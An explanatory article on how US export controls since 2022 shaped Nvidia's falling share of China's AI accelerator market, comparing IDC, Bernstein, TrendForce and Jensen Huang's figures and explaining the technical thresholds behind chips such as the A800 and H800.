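# US export controls and the fall in Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market

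## AI accelerators and US export licenses

Nvidia designs the chips that much of the world uses to train and run artificial intelligence. Its share of the Chinese market for those chips has fallen a long way. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, puts the share at about 95% before US export controls, in an interview that the Associated Press quotes in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The market research firm IDC put it at 55% for 2025, according to the Reuters report *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia’s lead shrinks* (Pan and Chen, 2026). Although the two figures come from different sources, people commonly compare them and name the US controls as the cause, as Huang does. Pan and Chen give a more mixed account, in which Beijing pushed government agencies and companies toward domestic chips after successive rounds of US controls had cut China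 off from Nvidia's best products.

The US government introduced the controls in August 2022, tightened them more than once in the following years, and partly relaxed them in January 2026. How much of Nvidia's decline they explain depends on which chips they blocked at each point. That depends on a few technical measures and some easily misread features of US export law. Most importantly, the law requires a license rather than banning any chip outright, and the effect of that requirement can range from a delay to a complete stop.

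### What the controls measure

An AI accelerator is a chip, or the card that carries it, built to do the arithmetic of AI models. Nearly all of that arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers. An accelerator has thousands of simple units that multiply and add in parallel, while an ordinary processor has a modest number of flexible cores that work through varied instructions. Companies use accelerators both to train models and to run them. Training passes examples through a model and, after each batch, corrects its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Running the model, which engineers call inference, uses the finished parameters to answer requests.

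US rules have relied on three properties of these chips. One is computing speed, the number of operations a chip performs per second. The same chip can usually perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, which are longer and more precise, so a raw count is misleading. The control list's current measure, total processing performance (TPP), corrects for this by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 500 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 8,000, and so does one that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

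Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) defines it as the total two-way transfer rate across all of a chip's inputs and outputs, excluding links to other chips in the same package. This bandwidth matters most in training. One accelerator would take too long to train a large model, so developers link thousands of them and divide the training examples among them. Each chip calculates its own corrections to the model's parameters, and the chips must combine these corrections before the next step can begin.

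For a model with 30 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, one full set of corrections comes to 60 gigabytes. A chip that sends 200 gigabytes per second needs 0.3 seconds to pass that set on once. At half that rate it needs 0.6 seconds, and a training run repeats the exchange many thousands of times. A model too large for one chip's memory creates still more traffic, because each chip holds a slice of the model and must pass intermediate results to its neighbors. Engineers can hide only some of the delay by overlapping communication with computation, so slow links leave fast arithmetic units idle.

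Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads and writes its own memory. The best accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right beside the processor. Bandwidth matters most when a language model is generating an answer. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again, while doing only about two operations with each parameter. The maximum speed for a single user is therefore proportional to memory bandwidth. With the same 60 gigabytes of parameters and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, each fetch takes 15 milliseconds, so the user can get at most about 67 tokens per second, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

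In practice, operators usually serve many users at once, so each fetch of the parameters serves all of them and computing speed matters more. Computing speed also matters more with long prompts, because the chip can process all of a prompt's tokens at once. But each user's conversation adds data that the chip must keep rereading, so memory bandwidth remains a serious constraint on most services.

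A chip designer can raise or lower these properties more or less separately. A chip with modest computing speed and fast memory would be a poor choice for training a large model but a respectable one for running it. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022), delivered at a public briefing, explained that the first published rule on AI accelerators, in October 2022, applied only to chips that passed a threshold for computing speed and also had a very fast interconnect. That test did not include memory bandwidth, but by January 2026 it was one of the two measures that decided how the government would review a license application. In between, Nvidia designed or altered several products to fall below the limits then in force, and these China-specific chips made up much of what it sold in China after 2022.

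### The control list and the license

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls on chips. Its main instrument is the Commerce Control List, which gives a code and technical description for each category of controlled goods, software and technology. The October 2022 rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) created entry 3A090 for high-performance chips and entry 4A090 for computers and assemblies that contain them, so building a chip into a server does not avoid the control. A chip listed under another entry, for instance because of its encryption functions, is subject to the same license requirement if its performance meets the limits of 3A090. The entry covers any company's chips that fit its technical description, so a competitor's chip with the same specifications as Nvidia's is treated the same way.

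Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item's control list entry and its destination. In 2022, items under 3A090 needed a license for China. The requirement covers direct exports, reexports from a third country, and transfers inside China. Since November 2023 it has also depended on where the buyer is headquartered, so a seller needs a license to supply, for example, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation that had set up a worldwide licensing system, and exporters wondered whether the older headquarters requirement had lapsed too. BIS has since confirmed that it had not lapsed, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*. In June 2026 the regulation's text still included the worldwide requirement, according to eCFR's *§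 742.6 Regional stability*, although BIS had said it would not enforce it.

The effect of a license requirement depends largely on the policy BIS uses to review applications, and two policies have mattered for AI accelerators bound for China. Under a presumption of denial, BIS normally refuses applications, and the applicant must show why it should not. The 2022 rule applied this policy to most applications, with an exception for chipmaking items going to plants in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application against stated conditions, with no default outcome. In January 2026, BIS moved Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less advanced products from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that exporters could certify, among other things, that US customers would not face shortages.

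In the paperwork section of the 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security forecast 100 more license applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they do not face a presumption of denial. Part of the effect of such a presumption is therefore to discourage applications, so a small number of recorded refusals would be weak evidence that a control had little effect. An approved license does not show that a sale took place either, because it does not oblige any Chinese customer to buy or the Chinese government to let the goods in.

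### Published rules and license letters

BIS can impose a license requirement by publishing a rule or by writing to a company. A rule appears in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, and binds everyone. It can take effect quickly. BIS issued the October 2022 rule without first asking for comments. Parts of it took effect on October 7 and the controls on chips on October 21, while the public had until December 12 to comment.

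A license letter is quicker and narrower. Export lawyers call it an "is informed" letter because BIS uses it to inform one recipient that certain shipments now need a license. The 2022 rule contains a typical provision of this kind, for items that might end up in Chinese supercomputers or advanced chip plants. The Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration must give or direct the notice, because of an unacceptable risk of misuse or diversion. The notice may be oral, but a written version must follow within two working days. *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) describes other letters that require the recipient to get a license before exporting to foreign buyers whom BIS has identified.

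Imposing license requirements by letter can have odd results. A questioner at Kendler's briefing pointed out that in the weeks before the October 2022 rule, Nvidia and its American rival AMD had announced new license requirements on their top chips after receiving letters from BIS, while the manufacturers who assemble those chips into computers had received no such letters. Kendler would not say whether the letters existed, but said that the published rule now governed, which extended the requirements to computer makers from October 21. BIS does not publish its letters, so the public record of what they required, and from what day, consists largely of what Nvidia and other companies chose or had to disclose.

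### Chips made in Taiwan, shipments to Hong Kong

Nvidia designs its accelerators but does not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan, and a finished card can travel from there to a Chinese data center without passing through the United States. US export law still applies because of the foreign direct product rule, which covers some goods made abroad if American technology was used to make them.

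The foreign-direct product rule for AI accelerators dates from October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets a two-part test, covering the product and its destination. First, the chip must meet the description in 3A090 or a related entry, and it must be either the direct product of certain technology or software subject to US regulations, or the output of a plant that is itself the direct product of American technology or software. A plant qualifies if just one "major component" has that origin, a term that covers any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Advanced chip plants everywhere depend on some American machines, so in practice an advanced accelerator from any leading foundry will meet this part of the test. Second, the seller must have "knowledge" that the chip is going to China or another listed country,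 into a computer or component bound for such a country, or to a company headquartered in one.

Kendler told the briefing that the rule would also cover Chinese chip designs that met the performance limits. A Chinese company that wants TSMC to make a powerful accelerator it has designed faces the same license requirement as Nvidia does when selling one in China. The controls therefore reduce Nvidia's share by blocking some of its sales, but they also limit that loss by holding back the companies that would otherwise replace it.

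The license requirement also applies to Hong Kong. Until 2020, US export law treated the city as a separate destination with easier terms. After China imposed a national security law there, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the city's separate entry. The bureau's *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020) states that the entry for China governs license requirements for Hong Kong from then on. Kendler confirmed in 2022 that this applied to the new chip controls. Macau still had separate requirements then, but the current rules on AI accelerators also cover it.

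### The government's reasons

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the 2022 rule on grounds of national security and foreign policy. It said China was using advanced computing to modernize its military, by making decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate and by improving autonomous systems for tasks such as radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said China was also using the same kind of hardware for calculations in designing and testing weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and was using AI surveillance tools to monitor and track its citizens without regard for their rights.

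BIS justified restricting a whole class of chips for all of China, instead of only refusing sales to the military, by citing military-civil fusion, a Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian and military research and industry. Most buyers of AI accelerators in China are commercial firms, but if chips and knowledge move freely between civilian and military users, an exporter cannot tell which sales are harmless, and a control that depends on knowing the end user will miss many harmful ones. The restriction was so costly to Nvidia because it was so broad.

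Kendler also said that policy on advanced chips would now "seek to maintain as large of a lead as possible." Earlier policy had aimed only to keep the United States ahead of its competitors by some margin. She said that BIS had drawn the measures narrowly to limit the harm to commerce, and that when it reviewed applications it would consider foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer could get a comparable product from someone else. That qualification may have looked minor in 2022, but it matters more once Huawei and other Chinese companies can supply their own accelerators, because refusing a license then denies China less computing power while Nvidia still loses the sale.

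## Where the 95% and 55% figures come from

IDC's 55% is Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, counted by unit regardless of power or price. Pan and Chen, who saw the IDC report for Reuters, put the total at about 4 million cards. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million (55%), AMD about 160,000 (4%) and Chinese vendors 1.65 million (41%). Huawei shipped roughly half of the Chinese vendors' cards. The article's headline describes the Chinese share as "nearly half" of the market, which somewhat overstates 41%.

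Pan and Chen give two causes: Beijing "grows increasingly cautious about dependence on foreign chips", and Washington has imposed "successive waves of U.S. export controls". They add that many of the computing centers that local governments built in 2025 came with "implicit directives" to buy Chinese. They credit IDC for the numbers but not for this explanation, which seems to be their own. Reuters corrected the article "to clarify attribution" without saying what it had changed. Journalists normally use "attribution" to mean the source of a statement, so the correction probably has no bearing on which government did more to reduce Nvidia's share.

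### The two halves of 2025

The annual total combines two very different halves of the year for Nvidia. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license for the H20, the best accelerator the company could still sell in China.

IDC had earlier estimated that over 1.9 million cards shipped in the first half of 2025, about 35% of them from Chinese brands, or about 665,000 Chinese cards and 1,235,000 foreign ones. Subtracting these from the full-year totals leaves about 985,000 Chinese and 1,125,000 foreign cards for the second half, a Chinese share of about 47%. Chinese shipments grew by nearly half between the two periods, while foreign shipments fell by only about 9%.

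Chinese vendors therefore shipped about 320,000 more cards in the second half than in the first, and foreign vendors shipped about 110,000 fewer. About a third of the Chinese gain came from the decline in foreign shipments and the rest from market growth. These figures don't show how many of the extra cards Nvidia would have sold if both governments had allowed it to.

All of these inputs are rounded. "Over 1.9 million" could mean 1.95 million, "about 35%" could be anything from 34.5% to 35.5%, and Nvidia's 2.2 million could be off by 50,000 either way. With those margins, the Chinese share in the second half was between about 45% and 49%. The fall in foreign shipments is much less certain and could be anywhere from 3% to 20%, because it is a small difference between two large numbers.

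According to IDC figures reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 cards in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier. It must therefore have shipped about 1.21 million in the first half of 2025, which fits the estimate of 1,235,000 for all foreign vendors, and about 990,000 in the second half. Its share would have been about 64% in the first half of 2025 and 47% in the second, when it was about the same as that of all the Chinese vendors combined. The 55% for the year is an average of those two shares, and Nvidia's share was already well below that when Reuters published the figure in April 2026.

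In the first half of 2026, the whole market was only about 5% larger than a year earlier. IDC counted 2.008 million cards, according to *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Nvidia shipped some 530,000 fewer cards and its rivals some 640,000 more, so in this period the rivals were mostly replacing Nvidia's cards. Reuters again named both governments' policies, according to 劉 (2026) in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*: Washington had narrowed the range of products Nvidia could sell, and Beijing required Chinese companies to get approval before importing the rest.

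### Nvidia's own figure

Huang seems to have introduced the 95% figure, which does not come from IDC, in May 2025 at Computex, a trade fair in Taipei where he took questions from journalists. In the transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure*, he puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at "nearly 95%" when Joe Biden became president and "only 50%" four years later. Cherney and Lee (2025) reported the claim for Reuters the same day in *Nvidia says US export controls on AI to China were ‘a failure’*.

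Huang gave no source for either number and did not define the market. Vaid (2025), in *US export curbs on AI chips to China 'a failure'*, took him to mean "China's AI chip market". That is a natural reading, but it leaves unclear whether Huang measured share by number of cards or by dollars, and whether he included the cheaper chips that companies use only to run models.

The 95% figure is dated to the start of Biden's presidency in January 2021, about nineteen months before the first controls on Nvidia's accelerators. The controls cannot explain any share Nvidia lost in those months. By June 2026 Huang was dating the 95% more loosely, to the time "before the export control banned Nvidia out of China", according to ABC News.

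Commentators have since compared Huang's 95% with IDC's 55%. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, for example, calls the 55% a major contraction from the company's "claimed 95%". The word "claimed" rightly signals caution about the 95%, but a bigger problem is that Huang and IDC disagree about the one period they both cover. In May 2025 Huang put Nvidia's share at 50% and said the rest was Chinese technology, whereas IDC's data for that half-year give Nvidia about 64% and Chinese brands about 35%.

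Huang may have been speaking loosely, or he may have meant share of revenue. In the same answer he complained that Nvidia had to sell weaker chips in China at lower average prices, which would reduce its share of spending by more than its share of cards. Either way, his 95% is comparable with his own 50% but not with IDC's 55%, which is a different measure.

### IDC's figures for other years

A fair comparison would use IDC's counts throughout, ideally starting before August 2022. IDC's summary for 2022 doesn't give Nvidia's share. Li, in *IDC*, reports from it that China spent $6.7 billion on servers with accelerators, 89% of it on servers with GPUs (graphics processing units). GPUs are the type of accelerator that Nvidia makes, but AMD and several Chinese companies make them too, so the 89% isn't Nvidia's share alone. The summary's other rankings cover the companies that build the servers.

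The summary for 2023 does divide cards by brand. According to Zhitong Finance's *IDC* (2024), Chinese brands shipped just over 200,000 of the nearly 1.4 million cards in the market, or about 14%. Foreign brands therefore had about 86%, which is the most Nvidia could have had. Its unit share fell by at most 31 percentage points between 2023 and 2025, while the usual comparison with 95% gives a fall of 40.

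| Period | All cards | Nvidia's share | Chinese vendors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | nearly 1.4 million | at most 86% | about 14% |
| First half of 2025 | over 1.9 million | about 64% (derived) | about 35% |
| Second half of 2025 (derived) | about 2.1 million | about 47% | about 47% |
| First half of 2026 | 2.008 million | 34% | 47% to 66% |

The last entry is a range because TechNode gives shares for only five Chinese vendors, which add up to 47%. AMD and the smaller Chinese companies split the remaining 19%. The figures also may not be comparable across years. The reports refer to "accelerator chips" in 2023, "AI accelerator cards" in 2025 and "data-center AI accelerators" in 2026, and IDC may have changed what it counts when the name changed.

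Despite these gaps, the table shows that foreign vendors still supplied roughly six of every seven cards in 2023, when the first US restrictions were in force all year. Most of the decline that IDC's data can document came later. But the table counts weak and strong cards equally, so it would miss any harm the early controls did by forcing Nvidia to sell weaker products.

Huang's 95% could still be right if it counts only GPUs. In 2023 GPUs made up 85% of IDC's total, or about 1.19 million cards, almost exactly the number that foreign brands shipped. If most of the Chinese cards were of other types, as Huawei's are, then foreign companies had nearly all of the GPU market even after the controls began, and a share of about 95% for Nvidia in 2021 would be unsurprising. The choice of market matters more in the latest data. 虎嗅网 reports that in the first half of 2026 other accelerators outsold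 GPUs for the first time, with 1.016 million cards. That leaves 992,000 GPUs, so Nvidia's 678,000 cards gave it 34% of all accelerators but about 68% of GPUs.

### Huang's "zero percent" and the missing revenue

In October 2025 Huang made a much stronger claim, telling the trading firm Citadel Securities in an interview that Nvidia was "100% out of China" and that its share there was "zero percent" (SlashGear, *Nvidia's Market Share Plummeted In China*). He added that Nvidia had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" (Fortune, 2025). But IDC's figures imply that about 990,000 Nvidia cards shipped in China in the second half of that year.

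Huang's and IDC's figures differ partly because Huang was describing a moment and IDC was adding up six months. Nvidia's quarterly results support him on the H20. The company reported about $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in late April 2025, none to customers in China in the next quarter, and only about $50 million in the quarter in which he gave the interview. His "zero" was close to the truth about what Nvidia itself was then selling to Chinese data centers, but it would be badly wrong as a market share for 2025.

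But the same results make IDC's total hard to understand. If all 1.21 million Nvidia cards in the first half of 2025 had been H20s from that $4.6 billion, they would have cost about $3,800 each, far less than the H20's actual price. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* gives figures that suggest a rough price. It reports that Nvidia took in $6.16 billion in revenue from China in the first half of 2024. It also reports estimates that China added 700,000 H20s that year, according to the Chinese magazine *Caijing*, or over a million, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

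If revenue had continued at the same rate, those counts would imply a price of $12,000 to $18,000 per H20. Accounting for rising revenue would raise that estimate, and excluding revenue from other products would lower it. Even at $12,000 a card, $4.6 billion would cover only about 380,000 H20s. Nvidia's quarter began in late January, so the $4.6 billion omits most of January's sales, but those sales are very unlikely to account for the other 830,000 cards.

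Cheaper cards are the best-supported explanation. IDC's count has always included more than the expensive chips that companies use to train large models, and 67% of the 2023 total was for inference. China spent $8.7 billion on GPU servers that year, or about $7,300 for each of the 1.19 million GPU cards, including the rest of the server. The average card was clearly inexpensive, although some cards may have gone into machines outside IDC's server figures.

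The arithmetic works for 2025 too. If about 380,000 of the Nvidia cards sold in the first half were H20s and all those sales then disappeared, 830,000 other cards would remain, not very far below the 990,000 sold in the second half. In that case, the license requirement would have removed Nvidia's most valuable product from the market without affecting most of its unit sales.

Late counting could explain some of the remaining gap. Nvidia records revenue when it sells a chip, but the chip may spend months with a distributor or a server maker before it reaches a data center. If IDC counts a card when the finished server ships, H20s that Nvidia sold in early 2025 would appear in its figures for the second half of the year. This is plausible, but the press accounts do not report when IDC counts a card. Chinese buyers certainly kept stocks, though the evidence is from earlier years. ChinaTalk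 describes a technology company that in 2023 paid one and a half to two times Nvidia's official prices and bought up chips that small distributors had stockpiled.

Unlicensed imports are real. ABC News mentions several recent cases of people smuggling Nvidia chips into China, and SlashGear mentions reports from 2024 that Chinese organizations were getting banned chips inside servers from companies such as Dell. Nvidia would book the revenue for such chips in another country, so they could help explain why the count is so high and the Chinese revenue so low. But nobody outside IDC seems to know whether the count includes them. According to 凤凰网's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026), IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's share in the first half of 2026, or whether they included the B200 and B300, newer chips that US rules bar from China. If IDC leaves smuggled chips out, Nvidia's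 true share is higher than the published one, and smuggling does not explain the missing revenue.

### Rival estimates

Estimates from two other firms put Nvidia's 2025 share of the Chinese market well below 55%. Bernstein, a brokerage and research firm, put it at about 40%, roughly the same as Huawei's, according to ABC News. Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, put all foreign suppliers together at 34% of China's AI server market. IDC's equivalent figure, for Nvidia and AMD, is 59%.

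The estimates for 2024 were much closer together, so whatever separated these measures happened in 2025. Bernstein put Nvidia's share at 66%, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia China market share to drastically decrease from 66% to 8%*. TrendForce's *NVIDIA and AMD Will Face Challenges in China’s AI Server Market* (2025) put the share of foreign chips at 63%. *Caijing*'s count of 700,000 H20s and 300,000 Huawei chips gives Nvidia 70% of those two products. SemiAnalysis's higher numbers, over a million H20s and 550,000 domestic chips, give about 65%. *Caijing* says most people in the Chinese industry do not believe the SemiAnalysis numbers, but the ratio is similar.

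One likely reason the estimates differ is that the firms weight cards differently. IDC has Nvidia shipping 2.7 times as many cards as Huawei, while Bernstein has the two companies about equal. Both could be right if Bernstein measures revenue or computing power and the average Huawei card provides about 2.7 times as much of it as the average Nvidia card.

Nvidia could quite possibly have 55% of unit sales but only about 40% of the computing power sold. According to a February 2026 study by the bank MUFG, cited in another Tom's Hardware article, Huawei's 910C comes close to Nvidia's H100 in computing power and far exceeds the H20, though it trails both in memory bandwidth. If Nvidia sold 55 of every 100 cards and each of the other 45 were twice as fast as one of Nvidia's, Nvidia's share of the computing power would be 55 out of 145, or 38%. The real speed ratio is unknown, since many Huawei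 cards are weaker than the 910C and any smuggled Nvidia chips are much stronger than the H20.

Nvidia's share of revenue could differ from its unit share in the same direction. Its average price in China fell because the controls left it with weaker products, as Huang complained, and if the H20 all but disappeared in the second half of 2025, the average must have fallen much further. Revenue share is arguably a better measure than a count of cards for shareholders and for US officials who want American companies to earn money in China, while computing power is a better measure for US officials who want to limit China's AI industry.

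TrendForce's figure may also be lower because the two firms define the market differently. TrendForce puts the chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves in a separate category, with 20% of the market in 2025. IDC's count includes about 381,000 cards from the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu, less than 10% of the market. Raising that share to 20% would require adding about 530,000 cards to IDC's count, which would lower the foreign share from 59% to 52%. Chips missing from IDC's count could therefore explain about 7 of the 25 points between the two firms. A stricter definition of an AI server that excludes machines with cheap Nvidia cards might explain much of the rest.

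In May 2025, just after the H20 license requirement, TrendForce expected the foreign share of China's AI chip market to fall from 63% to 41.5% for the year because of the new rule. It later put the actual share at 34%. Either the requirement hurt foreign sales more than TrendForce had expected, or something else was also reducing them.

The estimates for 2026 differ even more. Bernstein has predicted about 8% for Nvidia and 50% for Huawei, while TrendForce has predicted 21% for all foreign suppliers combined. IDC put Nvidia's share at 34% for the first half. Even if Nvidia shipped nothing in the second half and the market stayed the same size as in the first, its share for the year would be about 17% by IDC's count, roughly double Bernstein's forecast. Either Bernstein is measuring something else or its forecast was too low.

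### What a count of cards leaves out

A share of shipments covers only one period's deliveries. Nvidia's share of the accelerators in use in China is probably higher than its share of recent shipments, because data centers keep accelerators for years and foreign brands supplied most of them in earlier years.

Many of the cards that IDC counts are also barely used. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Chinese outlet TMTPost that China's AI computing centers offered 1.7 billion card-hours in the first half of 2024 and that customers used only 560 million, about a third. Companies and local governments had rushed to buy accelerators and put some of them in places with little demand or without staff who could run them. According to *Caijing*, use was lowest at centers owned by local governments and state telecom companies, partly because their domestic chips were harder to work with. If that was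 still true in 2025, Chinese vendors' share of the computing actually used was smaller than their share of shipments.

The count also excludes chips located outside China. When a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in a data center abroad, Nvidia earns money from it, but the chips count toward another country's total. If the company moved its work overseas because it could not get the chips at home, Nvidia's share in China falls even though the customer has not switched to a Chinese supplier.

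## The 2022 limit on computing speed and interconnect

The US first controlled exports of Nvidia's accelerators through a letter dated August 26, 2022, which immediately required the company to get a license to send the A100 or H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia. The A100 was Nvidia's best accelerator then on sale, and the H100 was its forthcoming successor. Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* quotes the filing in which Nvidia disclosed the requirement. It also covered servers containing either chip, such as Nvidia's DGX systems. According to Converge Digest, it extended to any future Nvidia chip whose peak computing speed and chip-to-chip data rate were both at or above roughly the A100's level.

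BIS rarely uses such letters, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022). The firm linked this one to a provision on military users in China, Russia and four other countries, but the letter covered every customer in China.

Nvidia had issued its forecast for the current quarter two days before the letter. It now disclosed that about $400 million of the forecast was potential sales to China that might need a license. Revenue for that quarter came to $5.93 billion, including $3.83 billion from data centers (*NVDA Q3 2023 Earnings*, 2022). That $400 million was therefore about 7% of the company's sales, or 10% of its data-center sales. Nvidia would lose all of it only if the affected customers got no licenses and bought nothing else.

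The letter could also disrupt work unrelated to Chinese customers, because Nvidia ran some of its own operations in China and Hong Kong. The company warned that it might not finish developing the H100 on time. Nvidia soon reported, in a second filing on September 1, that the government had allowed the exports it needed to develop the H100, according to SiliconANGLE (2022). It could also support US customers of the A100 until March 1, 2023, and handle orders and logistics for the A100 and H100 through Hong Kong until September 1, 2023. These permissions did not cover sales to Chinese customers. Nvidia later moved some testing, validation, supply and distribution work out of China and Hong Kong, according to a quarterly report by Nvidia (2023).

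### The two tests

The rule of October 7, 2022, which also restricted chipmaking equipment, replaced the letter's "roughly equivalent to the A100" with exact numbers and applied them to every company's chips. Under the new 3A090 entry, a chip needed a license for China only if it met two conditions at once:

- a two-way interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second or more, not counting links to volatile memory
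- a computing speed of 4,800 or more, calculated like total processing performance (TPP), a name that BIS adopted only in a later rule.

The entry joined the two conditions with the words "and any of the following", then listed several ways to calculate speed for different kinds of circuit. A chip had to meet both conditions to be covered, so one with ten times the speed limit but an interconnect of 599 gigabytes per second was outside the entry.

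The Bureau of Industry and Security added technical notes to prevent disputes about the numbers. Exporters had to use the highest figures the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. If a chip's score varied with the bit length, the highest score counted. Many Nvidia chips can skip zeros in data that follow a certain pattern, which doubles their advertised speed, but exporters had to ignore this doubling.

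The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its NVLink connections to other accelerators in the same server carry 300 gigabytes per second in each direction, according to the hardware appendix of *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021). Its speed score is 312 × 16 = 4,992 (its 8-bit and 4-bit speeds give the same result), which is 4% above the limit. Its NVLink bandwidth, counting both directions, is 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the limit. BIS evidently set both limits just low enough to cover the A100.

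The H100 is far above both limits. It performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of about 15,840, more than three times the limit. Its NVLink bandwidth is 900 gigabytes per second. The speed figure comes from Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board*, which lists it for the later H200, a chip with the same computing speed and better memory.

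### The A800 and H800

The entry covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could exempt a chip by lowering either its computing speed or its interconnect bandwidth. Nvidia lowered the bandwidth because that made the chip worse only at exchanging data with other chips, while lowering the speed would have made it worse at everything.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | Speed score (limit 4,800) | NVLink, GB/s (limit 600) | License needed for China, October 2022 to October 2023 |
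|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 990 trillion | about 15,840 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 990 trillion | about 15,840 | 400 | No |

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe the processors in the A800 and H800 as basically identical to those in the A100 and H100, apart from the slower interconnect and, on the H800, slower 64-bit arithmetic. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists the A800 with 80 gigabytes of memory and, in the faster version, a bandwidth of 2,039 gigabytes per second, the same as the A100. A model that fitted on one chip therefore ran no slower than on the original.

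Nvidia may have cut the H800's NVLink speed as low as 400 gigabytes per second because the rule counts every input and output, including the link to the host computer. On the H100 generation, that link adds 128 gigabytes per second, which brings the H800's total to 528. With 500 on NVLink, the total would have been 628 and the chip would have needed a license.

Nvidia told Reuters in November 2022 that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter, according to Euronews (2022). If that meant the calendar quarter, production began before BIS published the rule; if it meant Nvidia's financial quarter, production began at most about three weeks afterward. Either way, Nvidia had probably been working from the description in the August letter. The company said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's limit. A software setting that a buyer could undo would not have been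 enough, because 3A090 covers chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted bandwidth. Two large Chinese server makers, Inspur and H3C, were already building machines with the A800, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*.

Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023 and said that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. Their use must have been limited at first, since Nvidia had not begun shipping the chip in high volumes two months later.

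BIS expected its new requirements on advanced chips to bring in about 1,600 more license applications a year, but sellers of the A800 and H800 did not normally have to apply. These chips still fell under a weaker entry for anything that could perform 8 trillion operations per second, but it restricted sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea, not ordinary sales to China.

US officials had reasons to let Nvidia keep selling some chips in China. Reuters' *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules* (2023) reported that part of the strategy was to avoid a shock so great that Chinese companies would abandon US chips and redouble their efforts to develop their own. A chip executive told Reuters that regulators had tried to avoid immediate disruption while still degrading China's capability over time. A fixed limit on interconnect could do both. The A800 had two-thirds of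 the A100's NVLink bandwidth, but the H800 had only 44% of the H100's, and each later generation would have fallen further behind. Nvidia said the rule required it to make products with "an expanding gap between the two markets".

The rule did not require a similar gap in computing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's fastest chip in 2025 had 3.54 times the score of the best one exportable under the 2022 limits. But the best exportable chip in their comparison dates from 2023, and the limits would have allowed Nvidia to make a newer chip for China with full computing speed and slower links.

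### What the slower links cost a buyer

An H100 can send 450 gigabytes per second over NVLink, half of its two-way total, so it takes 0.13 seconds to send the 60 gigabytes of corrections for a model with 30 billion parameters. An H800, at 200 gigabytes per second, takes 0.3 seconds, though overlapping communication with computation can hide at least part of the difference.

NVLink carries data only within a server, usually among eight chips. Data between servers travels over a separate network such as InfiniBand, at about 50 gigabytes per second for each chip's network card. That speed was the same for an H800 as for an H100, so Nvidia's cut to NVLink speed slowed traffic inside the server but not the much slower traffic between servers.

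Industry experts told Reuters in May 2023 that the H800 would probably take 10% to 30% longer than Nvidia's fastest US chips on some AI tasks and could double some costs. They made these estimates before many customers had the chip. Reuters did not explain how a delay of at most 30% could double a cost, but high prices in China are one possible reason. If a buyer paid one and a half times the official price, as at least one Chinese technology company did in 2023, a job that took 30% longer would cost nearly twice as much in hardware.

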